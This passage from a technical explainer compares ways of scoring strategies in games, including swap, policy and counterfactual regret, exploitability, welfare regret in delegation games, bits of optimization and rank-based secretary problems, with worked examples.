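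*Internal regret* is the most the player could have gained by replacing one strategy with another wherever it occurred. Here the best replacement is Safe-B for Safe-D, which changes four rounds and gains 320. *Swap regret* allows a separate replacement for every strategy at once. Playing Risky-AC instead of Risky-CC gains another 120, so swap regret is 440. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) informally describes a player with no swap regret as having done as well as the best fixed action, both overall and within each set of rounds in which they chose a particular action.

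All three are cases of one formula, which Farina (2023), in *Learning in games*, calls Φ-regret:

Φ-regret = max_{φ ∈ Φ} Σ [U(φ(s_t), b_t) − U(s_t, b_t)].

Φ is a set of allowed changes. Each change is a rule φ that turns the strategy the player used into another strategy. Adding changes to Φ can raise the regret but never lower it.

| Allowed changes | Name | Where joint play tends if every player's average regret goes to zero |
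|---|---|---|
| Use one strategy throughout | External regret | Coarse correlated equilibria |
| Replace one strategy with another wherever it occurs | Internal regret | Correlated equilibria |
| Give every strategy its own replacement | Swap regret | Correlated equilibria |

The last column can be explained with a mediator who draws one round at random from the record and privately tells each player, as a recommendation, what they did in it. The record is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player could gain by disobeying the mediator while the others obey. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player could gain by committing to one strategy before hearing the recommendation. In the example, a player who hears "Safe-D" would gain by disobeying, even though no advance commitment would have helped. Farina proves that the record is within ε of a correlated equilibrium, where ε is the largest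 average internal regret of any player. The player above has an average internal regret of 3.2 per round.

Low external regret is a fairly weak guarantee outside zero-sum games. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) points out that a strategic opponent can manipulate players who keep only their external regret low. Low swap regret protects against this in games where everyone moves once, because in the long run the opponent can get no more than it would by announcing a strategy first and letting the player respond as well as possible.

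### When the opponent would have reacted

Keeping the opponent's recorded moves fixed makes sense if the opponent chose them all in advance, but it can be badly misleading if the opponent was reacting to the player. The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates the problem. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

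Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Against those fixed moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so the player who always defects has zero external regret. But if the player had actually cooperated in every round, the opponent would have done the same, and the player would have earned 300.

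Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that external regret uses an impossible benchmark in such cases. The opponent reacts to the moves the player made, while the benchmark player somehow secretly makes different ones. They define *policy regret*, which lets the opponent react to the benchmark player too:

policy regret = max_a Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t).

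Here u_t is the player's utility in round t, which depends on all the player's moves so far because the opponent responds to them. Always defecting has a policy regret of 300 − 104 = 196.

| Player's behaviour | Total utility | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Always cooperating has an external regret of 200 because defecting against the 100 recorded cooperations would have earned 500, although no player could earn that against tit-for-tat. External regret therefore favours the player who earned about a third as much. Arora, Dekel and Tewari warn that a learning algorithm can exploit this by steering the opponent into responses that make every alternative look bad.

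The benchmark in this definition is a single action, repeated every round. The best strategy against tit-for-tat cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, earning 302, which is 2 more than always cooperating and 198 more than always defecting. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses whole strategies as benchmarks. The opponent in its model responds only to the player's last few strategies, so a player who keeps using one strategy eventually faces a response that no longer changes. The benchmark is the strategy that does best against the response it would produce.

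A practical drawback of policy regret is that the record of play may not be enough to compute it. When a player always defects against tit-for-tat, the record is identical to one against an opponent who planned from the start to cooperate once and then defect 99 times. Against that second opponent, cooperating would have gained the player nothing, so the policy regret is zero. To determine whether the regret is 196 or 0, the scorer needs to know the opponent's strategy or be able to play against the same opponent again.

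Policy regret is also harder to keep low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent, because an opponent may base all its later responses on the player's first move. If the opponent remembers only the last m moves, a learner can repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and judge it by the batch average. Most of each batch then reflects how the opponent responds to that action. Batching slows learning, raising a bound on total regret over T rounds from order √T to order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants.

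Sometimes a player cannot keep both policy regret and external regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. If the player's last two actions were the same, repeating that action earns ½ and switching earns 1. If the last two actions differed, the player earns 0 whatever they do. The best plan is to repeat one action forever, which earns ½ per round. Its external regret is also about ½ per round, because switching would have earned 1 in each round. A player can eliminate this external regret only by earning almost nothing.

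The same paper argues that the conflict matters less when the opponent pursues its own interests. If both players use *stable* learning algorithms with low external regret, they also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves would hardly change what it does. If two such learners end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, each has little policy regret, because a few rounds of cooperation would not have changed the other's behaviour.

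*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much per round as two defectors, yet their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes a broader version of policy regret, whose benchmark strategy may react to the history and change over time. By that measure, both tit-for-tat players' regret stays low. Without restrictions on memory, no learner can guarantee low regret of this kind in the worst case, so the paper's algorithms require players to behave similarly after similar histories. Tit-for-tat is about as unstable as a strategy can be in this respect, since one defection completely changes its next move.

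External regret is a reasonable score when the player has almost no influence on the other players, as with a small investor in a large market. When their later moves depend on the player's earlier ones, policy regret measures lost utility better, though it is harder to compute.

### Regret at each decision point

The scores so far treat each round as a single choice of strategy. In a game such as poker, a strategy covers a vast number of decisions, one for each *information set*, which is a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart.

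Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, found a way to bound external regret by looking at each information set separately. They imagine that the player does everything possible to reach the set, while the opponent and chance behave as usual. The *counterfactual regret* at information set I is the average gain from the best single action there:

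R(I) = (1/T) · max_a Σ_t w_t(I) · [u_t(I, a) − u_t(I)].

In this formula, u_t(I) is the player's expected utility from I onward under the strategy used in round t, and u_t(I, a) is the expected utility from taking action a at I and otherwise keeping to that strategy. The weight w_t(I) is the probability that the others' moves would allow play to reach I. The player's own moves do not affect the weight, so a mistake counts even if the player never goes there. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that

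average external regret ≤ Σ_I max(R(I), 0).

One version of Risky-AC has an unused instruction to choose D after Safe. Against an opponent who picks heads half the time, its counterfactual regret at the start is zero, because switching to Safe would lead to D. After Safe, B beats D by 80, and this difference has a weight of 1 because only the player's own move decides whether play gets there. The choices after heads and tails are correct, so they add nothing. The bound is therefore 80, while the true regret is 20. If the unused instruction is B instead, the start contributes 20 and everything else contributes zero, so the bound is exact. The sum can greatly overstate the regret, but if it is zero, there is no external regret.

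The method pays off in large games, because the number of information sets grows far more slowly than the number of strategies. A learner can choose actions at each set in proportion to their accumulated positive regret. Average external regret is then at most

Δ · N · √A / √T,

where Δ is the range of utilities, N the number of the player's information sets, and A the largest number of actions at any of them. For the two-stage game this is 100 · 4 · √2 / √T, which falls to 5 after 12,800 rounds.

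External regret considers only one set of changes to a strategy, and sequential games allow many others. *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) compares several sets of these changes, called deviations. An *action deviation* changes the choice at one information set only. The faulty version of Risky-AC has no regret against action deviations, because neither changing the opening nor changing D helps on its own. A *counterfactual deviation* changes one choice and also changes earlier choices to lead play towards it. It can open with Safe and then take B, which gains 20.

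Even this can miss an improvement that requires two corrections together. Suppose the opponent picks heads with probability 0.9, and the player uses Safe-B with the unused instructions C after heads and E after tails. The player gets 90. If the player opens with Risky instead, correcting only the choice after heads also gives 0.9 · 100 = 90, and correcting only the choice after tails gives 40. Correcting both gives 94, so the player has an external regret of 4 even though no counterfactual deviation helps. Morrill corrected two earlier papers on this point after MacQueen (2022) found a counterexample in which a fixed strategy did better although no counterfactual deviation was profitable.

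*Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) studies a general class of *behavioral deviations*, which follow the order of play and the player's information. It singles out a subclass, partial sequence deviations, which replace a stretch of consecutive choices. These include several previously studied sets of deviations and still allow efficient learning in games of moderate length. In tests on benchmark games, learners that guarded against stronger sets of deviations typically gained more utility.

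### Swap regret in sequential games

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) explains why swap regret, the strongest measure, is difficult to use when players move several times. Swap regret has several competing definitions in these games. The strongest ones keep the useful guarantees but seemed intractable for learners, while the guarantees of the tractable ones are unclear.

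Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) confirm the suspicion about the strong version, swap regret, in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. They prove that a learner may need a number of rounds exponential in the size of the strategy description to reduce average swap regret to one over a polynomial in that size. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent fixes all its moves in advance. Earlier algorithms work in large games, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially as the target regret falls. So high swap regret after a few thousand rounds of a complicated game is weak evidence of poor play, because perhaps no learner could have guaranteed less.

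Internal regret has the opposite problem in large games, where it can be small even when play is poor. Someone who picks at random among the 1,024 policies of the fire-alarm problem uses each about once in 1,024 plays, so replacing any single policy with another can gain at most about a thousandth of the utility range per play, no matter how bad the random choices are. Anagnostides and colleagues note that this makes internal regret almost meaningless when the number of strategies is exponential.

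One workable compromise is to consider only *trigger deviations*, which Farina describes as a limited set of strategy changes for sequential games. Learners can guard against them with effort polynomial in the size of the game tree, and if all players do so, their joint play approaches a version of correlated equilibrium designed for these games. Noarov and colleagues offer a second compromise, in which the scorer chooses a collection of subsequences of rounds and requires low external regret on each one. A third is *profile swap regret*, which Anagnostides and colleagues report is low exactly when a strategic opponent cannot manipulate the learner. They also report efficient algorithms for it, so it is a good choice for a scorer mainly worried about manipulation.

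### Exploitability and approximate equilibrium

A scorer who does not know which opponent the player will meet can assume the worst possible one. Suppose the opponent in the two-stage game receives the negative of the player's utility. An opponent who sees Risky will then pick tails. Safe-B guarantees the player 90, the most any strategy can guarantee, while Risky-AC guarantees only 40. A strategy's *exploitability* is the best possible guarantee minus the strategy's own guarantee.

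| Strategy | Guaranteed utility | Exploitability | Regret if the opponent always picks heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-B | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Risky-AC | 40 | 50 | 0 |

Low exploitability limits how much damage any opponent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the player takes full advantage of a weak opponent. Against an opponent who always picks heads, Safe-B earns 10 less per round than it could. Risky-AC earns the maximum against that opponent but risks losing 50 to one who plays well. A player with zero exploitability can therefore finish a tournament behind a more exploitable one if the field includes enough weak players.

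The related measure for a whole group of strategies, one per player, is the *ε-equilibrium* (or ε-Nash equilibrium), in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. At ε = 0, everyone is playing a best response, which is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have average external regret below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, as Zinkevich and colleagues state. This is because the players' actual earnings cancel in the sum of their regrets, leaving the total of what each could gain by responding perfectly to the other's average strategy. With average regrets of 3 and 4, for example, neither player can gain more than 7. The result applies to strategies averaged over all the rounds, and the strategy a player used in the last round may be much easier to exploit.

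Finding the worst-case opponent can take too much computation in a large game. Zinkevich and colleagues could do it only for simplified versions of poker, and a strategy with low exploitability in those versions could still lose heavily in the full game to an opponent who uses distinctions the simplification removed. Exploitability is also a much less useful measure outside two-player zero-sum games. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver following one of them does very badly among drivers following the other.

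### A player's own utility and the group's

Every score so far uses the player's own utility function, so a player can score perfectly while the group does badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example with two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coastal road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's utility by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coastal road.

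Both cars are on the motorway and get 3 each. A car that switched to the coastal road would get 2, so neither has any regret. But if only one car used the motorway, it would get 6 and the other would get 2, an average of 4. The group's *welfare regret* is the best possible average minus the actual one, here 1 per car.

Sourbut and colleagues separate the two kinds of shortfall with two measures of capability. A player's *individual capability* is 1 − ε, where ε is the loss from not playing a best response, as a share of the range from the player's worst response to the best. This is one minus Turner's proportional regret, with the other players' strategies kept fixed. Both cars score 1. (An ε of 0.1 here means a tenth of the range, whereas in the usual definition of ε-equilibrium it means 0.1 units of utility.)

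*Collective capability* measures how far the players overcome the losses from pursuing their separate interests. It is the largest δ between 0 and 1 for which

average utility ≥ w_ε + δ · (w* − w_0).

Here w* is the best possible average, w_0 is the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest average consistent with the players' individual capabilities. For the two cars on the motorway, w_0 and w_ε are both 3 and w* is 4, so their collective capability is 0.

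In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the two measures point in opposite directions:

| Both players | Average utility | Individual capability | Collective capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator gets an individual capability of 0 because it is the worse of the two possible responses. Ranking pairs by individual capability alone would put the pair that earns 1 each above the pair that earns 3 each.

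The loss to the group can be almost total. If the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 are changed to 100, 99, 1, 0, defecting is still each player's best choice, but mutual defection now yields 1 each instead of 99, a loss of 98 per cent of the whole range of utilities. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any share below 100 per cent, there is a game in which perfectly capable players lose that share in the only equilibrium. They also show that small individual errors can cause large losses. For any ε above zero, there is a game in which exact best responses give every player the highest possible utility, but ε-best responses can leave the average close to the minimum.

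Welfare regret, unlike individual regret, requires a common unit for the players' utilities, which can't be determined from their choices alone. If the scorer triples the first car's utilities, the best possible average rises to 10, with only the first car on the motorway. The average with both cars on the motorway is now 6, so the welfare regret is 4 instead of 1, although each car's individual regret is still zero.

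The cars also have passengers, whose preferences may differ from what the cars maximize. A car can have no regret because it took its own best route, even though its passenger would have preferred a route with a view of the sea. Sourbut and colleagues bound the passengers' welfare regret by adding up how far each car's utility function departs from its passenger's, how much the cars lose through individual mistakes, and how much they lose by failing to cooperate. A further term corrects for any unequal weight the cars' utilities give the passengers. In simulations with randomly generated games, the passengers' average utility rose with each of the capability and alignment measures.

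In a second experiment, Sourbut and colleagues sampled play from another 100 randomly generated games of various sizes. They found it much easier to estimate whether two players had similar preferences than how capable they were. An observer who watches players of constant ability may never see the better outcomes they missed. Watching the players only together also doesn't show how well each would do alone, so the estimates of capability require observing them both together and alone.

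## Scoring a strategy by the ranks of the outcomes it reaches

Every kind of regret requires cardinal utilities, and often a scorer has only a ranking. A tournament organiser knows that entrants prefer first place to second and second to third, but not by how much. An *outcome-rank score* works from the ranking, in four steps:

1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst, allowing ties.
2. Choose a *default distribution*, the probability of each outcome if the player did not optimize.
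3. Score each outcome by its place in the ranking, usually by how rarely the default produces anything as good.
4. Average these scores over the outcomes the strategy leads to, weighted by their probabilities.

The fourth step is the risky one because it averages numbers that came from an ordering. Averaging does no harm in a one-player game without chance, since each strategy leads to a single outcome and any score that respects the ranking orders the strategies correctly. In the two-stage example, where a coin decides part of the result, averaging can put the wrong strategy first.

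### Bits of optimization

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a score of this kind for any process that steers towards outcomes it prefers. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, so each extra bit halves that fraction. If a player gets the second-best of eight outcomes, the fraction is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

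The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random, for example, would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets us add scores from independent tasks. If a player hits a target containing a quarter of the possibilities in one task (2 bits) and an eighth in another (3 bits), the combined target contains 1/32 of the combinations, which is 5 bits.

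Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. With a default distribution P₀, the score becomes

bits(o) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as o).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) recommends this version even when the outcomes are few enough to count, because the result is easy to interpret. For example, a score of two bits means that the default would have done this well one time in four. The score of an action or strategy is the average number of bits over its possible outcomes.

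Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, gives an example with ties, in which somebody tosses three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads have a probability of 1/8 and score 3 bits. Two or more heads have a probability of 1/2, so two heads score 1 bit, and one head scores 0.19 bits. The third head adds 2 bits, twice as much as the first two together, because getting all three is so much rarer.

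For the two-stage example, let the default be a player who chooses at random at every decision:

| Outcome | Default probability | Probability of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.415 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.678 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.193 |
| E | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging over each strategy's outcomes gives:

| Strategy | Bits | Regret |
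|---|---|---|
| Risky-AC | 1.839 | 20 |
| Risky-AE | 1.5 | 40 |
| Safe-B | 1.415 | 0 |
| Risky-CC | 0.678 | 50 |
| Risky-CE | 0.339 | 70 |
| Safe-D | 0.193 | 80 |

Safe-B, the only strategy without regret, comes third, below even Risky-AE, which ends in the game's worst outcome half the time. Random play rarely reaches A, so A gets a lot of credit in the score, although A's utility is only 10 more than B's.

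Even a player who makes no effort scores above zero bits on average. Altair points out that a randomly chosen state has an even chance of ranking above the middle, so the default amount of optimization is in a sense one bit. In the two-stage example, the random player averages 0.95 bits, so Risky-CC does worse than random despite its positive score of 0.678. Anyone who reports a score in bits should therefore also report the random player's average.

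*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to bring utilities back in with an alternative measure. It counts every utility from the worst outcome, takes the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and converts that share to bits. Random play in the example is worth 47.5, of which A contributes 12.5 and B 22.5, so A scores log₂(47.5/12.5) = 1.93 and B scores log₂(47.5/35) = 0.44. Safe-B still comes third, behind Risky-AC at 1.00 and Risky-AE at 0.96. Another fault, which the post points out, is that the formula depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome can never occur. If the scorer adds an imaginary outcome that is bad enough, the scores approach the ordinary bits, 3 for A and 1.415 for B, and the utilities hardly matter.

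### Points for places in the ranking

A simpler score leaves out the default distribution and gives each outcome points according to its rank, here 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D and 0 for E. Safe-B scores 3, as does Risky-AC (½ · 4 + ½ · 2), and Risky-AE scores 2. Safe-B moves from third place to joint first, even though the ranking of outcomes is unchanged.

Compared with Safe-B, Risky-AC offers a half chance of moving up from B to A and a half chance of moving down from B to C. Whether that is a good trade depends on the sizes of the two steps, and each score has its own answer:

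| Step in the ranking | Share of the range in utility | Share in rank points | Share in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to C | 30% | 25% | 16% |
| C to B | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| B to A | 10% | 25% | 53% |

The step from E to D makes up the rest. The step down from B is five times as large as the step up when measured in utility, the same size in rank points, and about half as large in bits.

A scorer who averages points over a gamble is using those points as a cardinal utility function. Spacing the points equally amounts to claiming that the player would accept an even chance of A or C in place of B. That is false for a player with the utilities in the example. If it were true of another player, the points would be that player's utilities.

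In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair concludes that a player needs a utility function to choose between gambles, but an observer doesn't need one to tell whether a state moved up the order.

### What the ranking settles by itself

Some comparisons come out the same whatever the points. One strategy *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least that good, and for some outcome more likely. To check this, list the probability that each strategy reaches each level of the ranking:

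| Strategy | A | B or better | C or better | D or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky-AC | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Risky-AE | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Risky-CC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky-CE | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Safe-D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Risky-AC dominates Risky-AE because it is at least as high in every column and higher in two. It also dominates the three strategies below it. Safe-B dominates Risky-CC, Risky-CE and Safe-D. Neither Safe-B nor Risky-AC dominates the other, because Risky-AC is higher in the first column and Safe-B is higher in the second.

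The table also shows why dominance doesn't depend on the points. With E at zero, a strategy's average score is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the size of the step up to that column's level. For rank points every step is 1, so Risky-AC gets ½ + ½ + 1 + 1 = 3. If one row is at least as high as another in every column and higher in at least one, its strategy scores higher whatever the positive steps are. If two rows cross, the scorer can put either strategy ahead by making the step large enough in a column where its row is higher.

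Dominance settles ten of the fifteen pairs in the example. The other five, including Safe-B against Risky-AC and Safe-B against Risky-AE, cannot be settled by ranking the outcomes alone. A scorer without cardinal utilities can report the ten results and leave the other five pairs open.

### The secretary problem

In some games, the payoff is based on rank. The standard example is the *secretary problem*, in which an employer interviews n candidates in random order, can compare only those seen so far, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. An employer who rejects everyone else has to hire the last candidate. Samuels (1993), in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*, defines secretary problems as the family in which the payoff depends on the candidates only through their ranks.

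The employer might want to maximize the chance of hiring the best candidate, or to minimize the expected rank of the person hired, where rank 1 is the best. Both goals are consistent with the same ranking, but the first gives one point for the best candidate and none for anyone else, while the second spaces the points equally across the ranks.

Even with only five candidates, backward induction gives different rules for the two goals. To maximize the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer rejects the first two and then takes the first who is better than everyone before. To minimize the expected rank of the hire, the employer rejects only the first, takes the second or third if that candidate is the best so far, takes the fourth if that candidate is the best or second-best so far, and otherwise takes the fifth.

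| Rank of the person hired | Rule for the single best | Rule for expected rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Expected rank | 2.20 | 2.05 |

Neither rule dominates the other, because the first gets the best candidate more often but is three times as likely as the second to end with the worst.

The difference grows enormously with more candidates. The rule for the single best rejects the first n/e of them, about 37 per cent, and succeeds with a probability of about 1/e, also 37 per cent. Bajnok and Semov (2015), in *The "Thirty-seven Percent Rule" and the Secretary Problem with Relative Ranks*, calculate the expected rank for any rule that rejects k candidates and then takes the first who beats them all:

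expected rank = (n + 1)/2 · [1/(k + 1) + k/n].

With 1,000 candidates and k = 368, the expected rank of the person hired is about 186. It is this high because the best candidate is sometimes among the 368 rejected. When that happens, nobody later can beat that candidate, so the employer must hire the last person in the queue, whose rank is about 500 on average. Rejecting only 31 candidates lowers the expected rank to about 31, but it also lowers the chance of hiring the best from 37 to 11 per cent.

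An employer who adjusts the standard during the search can do much better. Bajnok and Semov credit Dennis Lindley with finding the optimal strategy in 1961. Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and colleagues (1964), in *Optimal selection based on relative rank*, then proved that its expected rank approaches a constant as n grows:

∏ (1 + 2/k)^(1/(k+1)) ≈ 3.87, multiplied over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The product is 3.8695, which matches Samuels's figure. However many people apply, the employer can expect to hire roughly the fourth-best. The optimal strategy has no simple formula, but *The Secretary Problem of Minimizing the Expected Rank* (Krieger and Samuel-Cahn, 2009) gives a rule that does almost as well. The rule accepts the i-th candidate if their rank among those seen so far is at most c · i/(n + 1 − i), for a suitable constant c. Halfway through the queue, the employer accepts anyone in about the top c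 so far, and nine tenths of the way through, anyone in about the top 9c.

Bajnok and Semov also study payoffs between the two extremes. The employer gets n points for the best candidate, n − 1 for the second-best and so on, but nothing for anyone outside the top d. They consider rules that reject a fixed number of candidates and then hire the first who is better than a chosen member of the rejected group. Their computations suggest that the best achievable share of n points under such rules is about 37 per cent for d = 1, 51 per cent for d = 2, 77 per cent for d = 5 and 87 per cent for d = 8. With no cut-off, the share approaches 100 per cent as n grows. A score of 80 per cent could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the payoff scheme.

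A player scored by rank can still do better by seeing more than ranks. In Robbins' problem, the employer sees each candidate's numerical quality, drawn from a known distribution, and wants the lowest expected rank. Brice, Bruss and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes*, report that as the number of candidates grows, the lowest achievable expected rank approaches a limit between about 1.908 and 2.332, well below the 3.87 achievable from relative ranks alone. Nobody knows the exact limit, because the optimal decision at each step depends on every quality seen so far, and exact solutions exist only for up to four candidates. Brice and colleagues approximate the optimum for up to 100 candidates and find that remembering the two or three best so far is enough for near-optimal play.

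### Where the default distribution comes from

Yudkowsky describes the default as the probabilities of the outcomes in the absence of optimization. Bits then measure how surprised an observer would be by the result if they believed that nobody was optimizing. But there are many ways not to optimize, and even in the two-stage example the choice affects the order:

| Default | Safe-B | Risky-AC | Risky-AE |
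|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice at every decision | 1.415 | 1.839 | 1.5 |
| One of the six reduced strategies at random | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.292 |
| All five outcomes equally likely | 1.322 | 1.529 | 1.161 |

Safe-B is third in the first row, joint first in the second and second in the third.

One could also argue that a player who isn't trying would take the quiet option, Safe, and then choose at random between B and D. That default never reaches A, so A and any strategy with a chance of reaching it score infinitely many bits. C scores 1 bit, the same as B, because the default never ends in C. The formula needs a default that gives every outcome some chance. Random play usually does, but it can be a poor substitute for inaction, since moving a parked car's controls at random will make it crash.

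Another idea is to remove the player and see what happens. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives a case where this fails. A decent Go player is trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start playing badly. Removing the player makes a win more likely. If the master would win 99 games in 100, the player's own win scores about 0.01 bits, however well they played. A reply to the post argues that if the player's goal is for their side to win, then not letting the master play is a failure to optimize, and if the goal is to win by their own play, the master's wins shouldn't count. The reply works, but the score then depends on a more precise description of the goal than "win".

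In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic of the measure objects that the number of bits seems to depend on the observer's ignorance. The more an observer knows about how a player works, the less surprising the player's success is, so to an observer who knew everything, nothing would be optimizing. The reply is that the default describes a world without the optimizer. Learning more about the player makes the result less surprising overall but doesn't change how surprising it would have been without the player.

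Another critic thinks that finding the default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default that reflects this already includes the difficulty of the task, which is much of what the score was supposed to measure. Altair largely accepts that the score depends on the default. In his example, space probes land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottom of craters. This result is ordinary to someone who knows about the craters, but surprising compared with all the landscapes the planet might have had. He concludes that there isn't always an objective way to measure optimization, and that the prior should depend on what the scorer wants to compare against.

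The difficulty is smaller in a game with written rules, because the decision points and options are known. Choosing randomly at each decision point is a natural default. The table above shows that it is still worth repeating the calculation with a second default and withdrawing any comparison whose result changes.

### The size of the outcome space and the effort of the search

Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score mostly reflects how large the space of possibilities is. This is a serious problem for the counting version. If the scorer divides D into 1,000 varieties, say by the colour of a consolation prize, B becomes the second-best of 1,004 outcomes and its score rises from 1.3 bits to 9. With a default distribution, B's score stays the same because the 1,000 varieties share D's original probability of 0.25.

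Bits from different games are hard to compare, even if both scorers used random play as the default, because enlarging a game can change a strategy's score. If we add a third option after Safe that is worse than every other outcome, a random player reaches B less often, so Safe-B rises from 1.415 to 1.778 bits and Risky-AC from 1.839 to 1.942, although neither strategy has changed. These increases are the same whether the new outcome has a utility of −1 or −910, whereas proportional regret barely changes in the first case and collapses in the second.

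The score also doesn't measure how hard the player had to work. A critic in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco, so pressing the first earns vastly more bits for the same effort. Yudkowsky replies to a similar objection that effort is a separate quantity and that the difficulty of a search depends on who is searching. Chess, for example, might be trivial for a mind that can easily write a chess program.

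People who build search algorithms usually care about effort, but the measure does not count attempts. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one participant says the measure has little practical use, and another replies that it already implicitly includes resources such as computing time and memory. That is right when the resources used affect the outcome, as in a timed game, where a player who thinks for too long loses. But if two players reach the same outcome and one used a thousand times as much computing power, they get the same score unless the ranking accounts for computing power.

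### Luck and skill

Computing the averages above requires knowing the strategy. Someone who sees only one play can easily mistake luck for skill. A player who chooses at random reaches A one time in eight, and on that play scores 3 bits, which is more than any strategy in the game achieves on average.

A high score in bits can be evidence against good play. Suppose the observer knows that the player either chooses at random or always follows Safe-B, the best strategy. If the play ends in A, the score is the highest possible, but the player must have chosen at random, since Safe-B never reaches A. If it ends in B, the score is less than half as high, but B is four times as likely under Safe-B as under random play.

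One of Yudkowsky's commenters makes the general point that the score uses the probability of doing *at least* this well by default, whereas a test for optimization should compare the probabilities of the actual result with and without an optimizer. If every optimizer being considered would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 times. Bits measure how unusual a result is under the default, but not how it compares with what a skilled player would have done.

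Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests testing for robustness by changing the starting conditions and checking whether the result still ranks high. In the two-stage example, the scorer can replay each strategy with the other side of the coin. Safe-B gets 1.415 bits either way, Risky-AC gets 3 or 0.678, and Risky-AE gets 3 or 0. If the scorer goes by the lower figure, Safe-B comes first, and the comparison no longer needs a default distribution because it uses only each strategy's worst outcome. But this standard is very cautious. It also puts Safe-D above Risky-AE, because D is better than E, although Risky-AE has five times the expected utility.

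### Ranks over time

Many games have no single final outcome. A firm has good and bad years, and ranking the years doesn't determine how good the decade was. Suppose the ranking from A to E applies to each of three periods. One player gets B every time, and another gets A twice and then E.

| Way of combining the periods | B, B, B | A, A, E |
|---|---|---|
| Worst period | B | E |
| Median period | B | A |
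| Best period | B | A |
| Last period | B | E |
| Sum of rank points | 9 | 8 |
| Sum of bits | 4.2 | 6.0 |

The first four rows use only the order of the outcomes, and two favor each player. The last two rows use numbers, and they disagree for the same reason as before. Without numbers, the scorer can rank one sequence above another only if it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one, and neither of these sequences meets that condition.

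Requiring each period to be at least as good as the one before would rule out a player who accepts some bad years to build up for later ones. Altair describes such investment as common among agents, which may move down the ranking for a while and then pass a rival that rose steadily. The choice of end point therefore matters too, since ending the scoring early makes an agent that invests look incompetent.

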